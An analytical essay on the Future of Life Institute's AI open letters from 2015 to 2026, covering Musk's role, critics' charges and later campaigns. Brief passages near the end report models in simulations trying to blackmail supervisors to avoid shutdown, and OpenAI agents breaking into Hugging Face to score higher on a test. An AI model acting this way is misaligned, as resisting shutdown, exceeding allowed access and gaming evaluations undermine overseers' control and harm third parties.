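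The earlier letters had given FLI little practice at writing an AI letter quickly, since it and its partners had prepared all three around conferences. Managing a list of signatories was the task FLI had done most often, yet it still displayed false signatures in 2023.

A larger budget is a serious rival explanation. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. Musk's much smaller gift of 2015 had mostly gone to outside researchers, but with Buterin's money FLI could employ people who could put other work aside for a letter.

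The pause letter's signatories include FLI's director of policy, its director of US policy and an AI policy researcher. A paid policy staff could draft a text, approach hundreds of experts and brief reporters within two weeks, which would have been very hard for volunteers with other jobs.

Money doesn't explain the 2023 letter's popularity. FLI was already rich when it published the nuclear letter and still rich when it worked with The Elders. In July 2015, when FLI had a very small payroll, its autonomous-weapons letter collected about 13,000 signatures in a day.

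### Famous names

Musk's fame and FLI's history overlap as explanations, because FLI had Musk's support partly as a result of his signing its letters and giving it money since 2015. His support is probably the clearest example of something FLI carried over from the earlier letters to the pause letter. But he had also signed a letter that wasn't FLI's, the robotics founders' letter of 2017, and might well have signed another organisation's letter on AI in 2023 if asked.

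The press noticed Musk's signature. Fortune's headline on 29 March named Musk and Wozniak, although Bengio and Russell were above them on the list and knew far more about AI. Two months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) still described the pause letter as signed by "Elon Musk and numerous others working in the field".

Struckman and Kupiec believe that experts' signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous, but they also complain that only the opinions of a few public figures, such as Musk and Tegmark, reached the public. Both can be true if editors wanted Musk for the headline and needed the professors to justify running the story. The opening sentence of a press release that PR Newswire (2023) distributed in Montreal on 29 March names Bengio, a professor, but not Musk.

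Coverage of AI risk didn't depend on Musk, since the extinction statement made news without him among its first 50 names. But by then reporters had been writing about the subject for two months, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed. FLI had no such signatories in March, so Musk probably helped it more than he would have helped the Center.

### Why so many people heard about it

FLI's experience explains least about how far the letter reached. FLI's nuclear letter and its letter with The Elders attracted much less attention, and two other groups of organisers attracted wide attention when AI was in the news. The simplest explanation is that by March 2023 millions of people had tried ChatGPT. They already knew what a language model was, and many had wondered how it might affect their jobs.

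The autonomous-weapons letter had over 20,000 signatures by some point in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, so FLI and its partners could win wide support for an AI letter without a popular product in the news. Musk and Hawking had signed it, and killer robots are easy to picture. The 2023 letter differed mainly in the argument that followed, when companies, politicians and rival groups of researchers all felt they had to respond. A demand to stop particular companies from training particular systems would have made little sense to most readers in 2015, whoever had signed it.

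The 2023 letter would probably have had much the same headlines if another organisation had published the same text on 29 March 2023 with the same names at the top. The hard part for a newcomer would have been getting Bengio, Russell, Musk and Wozniak to agree to one text within two weeks, and FLI's eight years of letters, conferences and grants gave it a real advantage in doing that.

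## What the earlier letters did for and against FLI's credibility

By March 2023 FLI had been warning about AI for eight years, so nobody could fairly say it had taken up the subject only when ChatGPT became popular. Bengio and Russell had signed its letters in 2015, and California's legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles. But FLI also had a long association with Musk, and its earlier letters carried the signatures of people who now ran laboratories it wanted to pause.

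### Who relied on the record

FLI itself made the most use of the Asilomar principles. It quoted one in the pause letter, and in December 2026 its home page still carried a description of FLI as "best known for developing the Asilomar AI governance principles".

Journalists do rely on FLI's record, but mainly on its record since 2023. When Reuters covered the pause letter, it mentioned the Musk Foundation's donations but none of the earlier letters. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) and Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) both mentioned the pause letter when they reported on newer FLI campaigns. In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* took its definition of superintelligence from an FLI petition and introduced Tegmark as an MIT professor who specialises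 in AI research.

Evidence from officials is thinner. Apart from California, the best example is UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. According to the Future of Life Institute's FAQs, UNESCO used the pause letter to urge member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. That example also concerns the 2023 letter, and it relies on FLI's own account.

The earlier letters probably helped FLI more with the people it asked to sign than with the public. A professor who had signed in 2015 and never regretted it had some reason to trust the next request, while most newspaper readers in 2023 had never heard of FLI. The institute also exaggerates its seniority by calling itself "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank", since MIRI, which still exists, was already working on AI when FLI began.

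### Musk as donor, adviser and competitor

Musk advised FLI, had signed both 2015 letters, and had given the $10 million that launched FLI's grant programme. His foundation gave another €3,531,696 in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, which called the foundation FLI's largest listed donor. Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency that year was worth far more on paper. Reuters corrected its article to describe the Musk Foundation as "a major donor" to FLI instead of its "primary" donor.

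Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. When an organisation he had funded asked everyone to stop at GPT-4, OpenAI's newest product, people suspected that theLETTER was meant to help him against OpenAI. Spinellis made a broader charge in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, that the limit fitted GPT-4 so exactly that other companies, including many that employed signatories, could improve their own systems while OpenAI waited.

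Tegmark told Reuters that he found the accusation "quite hilarious". He said Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that "this is not about one company". FLI adds in its FAQs that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. But a pause that stops only the leader helps its rivals even if they don't catch up completely, so Spinellis had a point. His point applies to any pause at the frontier, though, whoever proposes it.

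Then in July 2023, well before the six months were over, Musk announced xAI. This did not break the letter's terms, because the new company was not training a system more powerful than GPT-4. But the signatories had complained of an "out-of-control race", and Musk, the fourth person on their list, had just joined it. Dawn still mentioned this in 2026, in the same sentence as the letter's 30,000 signatures.

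Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made him look even less disinterested. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, reported that he had supported turning OpenAI into a for-profit business and insisted that it raise billions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes his 2026 testimony about how the founders sought enough money to compete with Google. Some of their talks took place in 2017, the year of the Asilomar conference, which Musk had sponsored. In a counterclaim, OpenAI (2025) accused him of "continued attacks" and a "fake takeover bid".

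OpenAI was Musk's opponent in court and chose which emails to publish, so they are one side's evidence. A person can also fear AI and want to build it first. Still, few people would now accept Musk as neutral on whether his competitors should slow down.

FLI's association with Musk has also caused trouble for other organisations. By October 2025 OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, suggesting that they were connected to Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Encode, a group that opposed OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, had received money from FLI, where Musk was an adviser, according to an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. If such funding counts as a connection, OpenAI could link Musk to anyone FLI had funded. Founders of the groups said they had taken no money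 from him.

None of this affects the case for a pause. Bengio and Russell also signed, and neither ran a company that competed with OpenAI. But readers who couldn't assess the argument themselves had to go by who supported it, and FLI had listed Musk near the top.

### The charge of ignoring present harms

The pause letter cited twelve pieces of research for the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. Within days, Reuters found four researchers who objected to being cited. Three of them, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had helped write "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 critique of large language models. Mitchell said the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

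The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had argued that existing AI could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI didn't need human-level intelligence to make those dangers worse. She also thought it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about misinformation, which had reportedly increased on Twitter after he bought the company.

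Tegmark replied that citing people means only that "they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. Citations normally work that way, but Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" rejected that very sentence because they considered "human-competitive intelligence" to be hype. Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety would publish the extinction statement two months later, was also cited but stood by the letter.

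The "Stochastic Parrots" authors set out their own position in DAIR (2023), a statement on the website of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter addressed none of three harms that AI was already causing:

- companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build products that enrich a few firms
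- a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the "information ecosystem"
- power concentrated in a few hands, which deepens inequality

"None" is too strong. The signatories' question about propaganda, their request for watermarks and their objection to "unelected tech leaders" all relate to the second and third harms. The charge is fair on the first harm, because the letter does not mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work companies use without permission.

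A more serious objection is that the pause, the letter's main demand, would not have stopped any of these three harms, even if every laboratory had obeyed at once. According to FLI's FAQs, the pause would not affect systems already on the market.

The DAIR statement also calls for different remedies. It says companies should disclose their training data and the design of their models, and answer for what their products generate. Gig workers, artists and migrants who face automated border controls should have a say in the decisions, which should not be left to academics "financially beholden to Silicon Valley." The statement rejects the idea that society must "adapt" to AI, since companies choose to build these systems for profit and regulators can change that choice. On this view, a pause would affect only the speed of AI development, and companies would still choose its direction.

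They attributed FLI's priorities to longtermism, which they called dangerous, and associated the institute with a future of "posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people. TRT World's *Utopian and dystopian scenarios of AI do not lead to concrete regulations* shows why critics find this thinking alarming by quoting Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least ten billion human lives. The calculation depends on counting future lives, as do the sums behind Asilomar principle 21. By that reckoning, reducing existential risk would always take priority over an injustice to a few million data workers. But the pause letter doesn't depend on such arithmetic, because its signatories ask about jobs, propaganda and control of a civilisation that already exists.

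In its FAQs, FLI answered "absolutely not" when asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on workers, weapons and environmental damage, and said it had supported the EU AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. It wrote that work on present harms and work on future risks were "not mutually exclusive". The autonomous-weapons letter is good evidence for this reply, because it concerned people killing other people with fairly simple machines. FLI's record on bias is much weaker, and none of the 23 Asilomar principles mentions bias.

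FLI seems to have taken the criticism seriously. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice on licensing AI, subtitled "On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats" on FLI's website. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

It is hard to show that talk of catastrophe distracts from other harms. The amount of attention isn't fixed, and Reuters reported the critics' views because the pause letter was in the news. If FLI's account of UNESCO is right, the letter also somewhat helped an agency with a broad programme on AI ethics. But politicians have limited time, and nobody knows what they would have done in 2023 without the letter.

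### What the signatories did next

Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Sutskever and Musk signed the January 2015 letter. So did Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models. Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI later that year, and it became a legal entity on 8 December, according to its court filing. By 2023, companies that these men ran or had founded were competing to build the systems FLI wanted to halt.

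This was consistent with what they had signed, although it looks like hypocrisy at first. The January 2015 letter asked only for research, which a company can fund while building ever more powerful models, and some did. OpenAI published a document on GPT-4's risks that described how someone could prompt the model to trick a worker into solving a captcha, a test meant to keep automated programs out of websites. The 2015 signatories might even have considered that document a small success.

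The Asilomar Principles are a harder test of FLI's credibility. Hassabis and Altman both took part in the conference that produced principle 5, on race avoidance. Reuters reported that rival companies "rushed to launch similar products" after ChatGPT's release. That sounds like the race the principle was meant to prevent, though nobody had agreed on safety standards to judge it by.

Principle 22 called for strict control of self-improving systems. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports Amodei's view in September 2026 that AI was speeding up partly because it could help build its successors. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that a company's controls could fail.

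| Text | Request | What the companies did | Did they break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Built stronger models and did some safety research | No |
| Asilomar principle 5 | Cooperation to avoid cutting corners on safety standards | Hurried out rival products | Perhaps, but there were no shared standards |
| Asilomar principle 22 | Strict control of systems designed to improve themselves | Used AI to help build AI, with controls that sometimes failed | Arguably, depending on "strict" and "designed" |

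The texts were vague, and even a regulator with unlimited powers could not have punished anyone under principle 5. More specific promises may not be enough either. In December 2025, FLI announced that AI companies' safety practices fell short of their own public commitments. FLI campaigns against these companies, so it is not a neutral judge, but if it is right, companies also break promises they wrote themselves. In a February 2026 statement on FLI's website, Tegmark said that safety must not depend on "a company's internal policy" and that legislators should put limits into law.

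FLI itself blamed competitive pressure, which is a more charitable explanation, and events in 2026 partly support it. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Altman agreed on the "need to pace the frontier" and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, three and a half years after the pause letter quoted OpenAI on independent review.

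Competitive pressure doesn't explain everything, however. Musk chose to start a second AI company. In March 2023 FLI offered the heads of the leading laboratories a chance to call for a joint halt, which would have removed the disadvantage of stopping alone. None of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed. They may have doubted that the others would keep their word, or they may have wanted to continue. Their support in 2026 for a general slowdown doesn't show which reason applied, because saying publicly that everyone should slow down required little of them.

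### Crying wolf

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) called the May 2023 extinction statement "yet another warning". FLI had been issuing warnings since 2015, and people tend to stop listening when they hear many warnings and see no disaster. Whether they would have good reason to stop listening to FLI depends on what it had predicted.

The texts of 2015 to 2017 contain few predictions. The January 2015 letter predicted that AI would keep improving and attract more money as it did, which was correct but understated what followed. The autonomous-weapons letter was also roughly right about how soon such weapons would arrive. The Asilomar Principles advised against assuming upper limits on what AI could do, and AI has since passed several limits that people might have assumed in 2017. None of these texts predicted a catastrophe by a particular date, so none has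 been proved wrong on that point.

The research document attached to the January 2015 letter has held up best. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark warned that a system might resist being switched off, and TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of models that attempted to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown. The document's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps collecting its own dirt also has a real counterpart. In July 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, might hold material about the test they were taking, broke in, and obtained information that helped them score higher.

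This credit is limited. The blackmail happened in simulations that researchers had set up, and the ideas in the document were partly other people's. The letter that thousands of people signed mentioned only "pitfalls", which is too vague to count as a prediction. A warning without a date or a description can't turn out to be false, so it can't earn much credit when something goes wrong.

FLI's more recent statements are easier to test. Its press release for the superintelligence statement says leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. Tegmark told CBS News that with an unrestricted race, the probability of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%". If superintelligence has not arrived by the mid-2030s, critics will have a much better case than they have now that FLI raised a false alarm.

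### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 FLI released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". Its introduction defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

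AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities as signatories at the release. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, was among them. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which carries a later date, also lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; the retired admiral Mike Mullen; evangelical leaders; an adviser to the Pope; and Prince Harry. It does not name Musk among the signatories.

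The new statement addresses several of the earlier letters' problems. Bannon and Rice both signed it, so it is hard to present as a manoeuvre by one company's owner or one party. The prohibition has no expiry date, so reporters can't announce after six months that it failed. A prohibition is also a matter for governments, whereas the pause letter first asked the laboratories to restrain themselves.

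It does less about present harms. The introduction mentions economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties, but the demand concerns machines that don't exist yet, so a company that exploits data workers could support it without hypocrisy.

The statement also lacks detail. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, and others objected that it doesn't explain how to carry out a moratorium, which would be difficult. Scott Alexander, who had attended the Asilomar conference, was among those who replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi similarly thought that such a statement needn't ask for a particular policy. This is a fair defence of a first step, but by 2025 FLI had been publishing open letters for ten years. The statement doesn't specify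 who would decide whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. The signatories also differ over what they are asking for. The press release's headline refers to a prohibition, while Russell says in the body that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

FLI also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development of AI. Tegmark concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, because the other 95 percent could include people who are undecided or who want light regulation and fast progress. The 64 percent figure was impressive enough, and it was about superintelligence.

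Signature counts vary widely. The lower figure for 2026 comes from the Future of Life Institute's own page for the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

| Date of the count | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | over 15,000 | Future of Life Institute newsletter |
| Soon after the release | 32,214 | thezvi |
| Soon after the release | over 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō | Future of Life Institute, statement's own page |
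| September 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, main website |

The last two figures are hard to reconcile. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may have brought many new signatures, but the main website showed 134,015 in both August and November. More likely, the two pages count differently or one was out of date. By either count, the statement has at least twice as many signatures as the pause letter, so ordinary people do not seem to have tired of FLI's warnings.

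FLI's statement has also been useful to campaigners. In September 2026 Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, cited its signatories as evidence of political momentum. Miotti runs ControlAI, which promotes a ban. He reported that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced similar legislation in the United States. The break-in and a widely reported resignation from Anthropic gave politicians more immediate reasons to act, but FLI's statement had already supplied the demand for a prohibition.

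### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 FLI returned to a list of principles with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, explains that the partners wrote it at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dates that meeting to 26–28 January. Unions, churches and consumer groups took part, whereas the Asilomar process had mostly involved researchers, companies and their funders.

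Only a handful of the 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) are about losing control of very powerful systems. Others would require companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts, label AI-generated content, and stop exploiting children's emotional attachment. Developers would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm.

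FLI reused some of its 2017 wording in the 2026 principles. Humans should again choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The Asilomar principle that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm now also covers "who is responsible". The 2017 signatories wanted strict control of AI systems designed to improve themselves, while the 2026 endorsers want no systems that would do so autonomously. People would gain rights over what companies infer about them, which partly meets Blue and Hogan's complaint that the 2017 principle covered only data people generate. Another principle is that companies should not have undue influence over the rules that govern them.

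These changes answer much of the 2023 criticism. DAIR had asked for labels on synthetic media and accountability for builders, and the declaration includes both. DAIR had also accused FLI of wanting a future of posthumans and digital people. In 2026 FLI endorsed a text that condemns an "influential fringe" for advocating the replacement of humanity and opposes designing AI systems that deserve legal personhood, which would presumably include digital people. The endorsement doesn't show what FLI's founders believed in 2023, but anyone who repeats the charge now has to explain it.

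Some former doubters, and some critics of FLI's allies, endorsed it. They include Vardi, who had disagreed with nearly every line of the pause letter, and Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker, whom Blue and Hogan count among the critical scholars. Common Cause, whose documentation of misinformation on Twitter had counted against Musk in 2023, endorsed it as an organisation, but DAIR did not.

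The principles still omit two of DAIR's concerns. None requires companies to disclose their training data, and none mentions bias or discrimination, although Reuters had reported that critics accused FLI of neglecting racist and sexist bias. Perhaps a coalition that ranged from Bannon to progressive Democrats couldn't agree on how to address bias.

The list of endorsers also needed better checking. Several organisations appear twice, and the entry for the head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, wrongly lists Vardi's professorship at Rice University as his. These mistakes are minor compared with the false signatures of 2023, but FLI had already had three years to improve its checking.

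### Criticism in 2026

Despite all these changes, sceptics still thought in November 2026 that talk of doomsday drew attention from AI's immediate effects, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. They also feared it could produce rules that favour the largest companies. LeCun, who had signed FLI's letter in January 2015, considered "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. The declaration's principles against monopolies and corporate influence are aimed at the same danger, though a giant company could still find strict oversight easier to afford than a small one would.

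Standart's *Зловещо предупреждение за изкуствения интелект стресна света*, a Bulgarian newspaper report from September 2026, says that Trump called warnings of an AI apocalypse a hoax and that Huang rejected such scenarios as irresponsible and unscientific. Huang's signature is still on FLI's page for the January 2015 letter. The drawback of making that letter so easy to sign is that he can reject these scenarios without contradicting himself, because the letter contains none of them.

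Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a more considered case, in reply to an article by Miotti. It describes fears of a takeover as a theme from science fiction that might drown out sober discussion. It argues that the same AI that could design a virus could also help develop a vaccine, and that slowing AI down might leave people without the tools to deal with asteroids or climate change. The writer favours government standards and independent testing. The vaccine argument works well against a halt to all advanced AI but less well against FLI's current position, since the superintelligence statement's supporters want AI tools for medicine and oppose only systems that surpass people at nearly everything. They do have to show that developers can build those tools without drifting into superintelligence.

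FLI is also more political than it was. In February 2026 it launched an advertising campaign in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million. Dawn reported that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accused FLI of "doomerism" that would help China win the AI race. In October, thezvi's *AI #189* described personal attacks on anyone associated with AI safety, apparently meant to make the subject partisan. *Statement* (Kleinman, 2026), FLI's response to the Senate results in the midterm elections, announced that "the pro-human movement is winning". Advertising and electoral politics may well do more to change the law than another letter signed by professors would. But a researcher who signed a letter in 2015 to support work on reliable software could reasonably hesitate to be associated with commentary on a Senate race.
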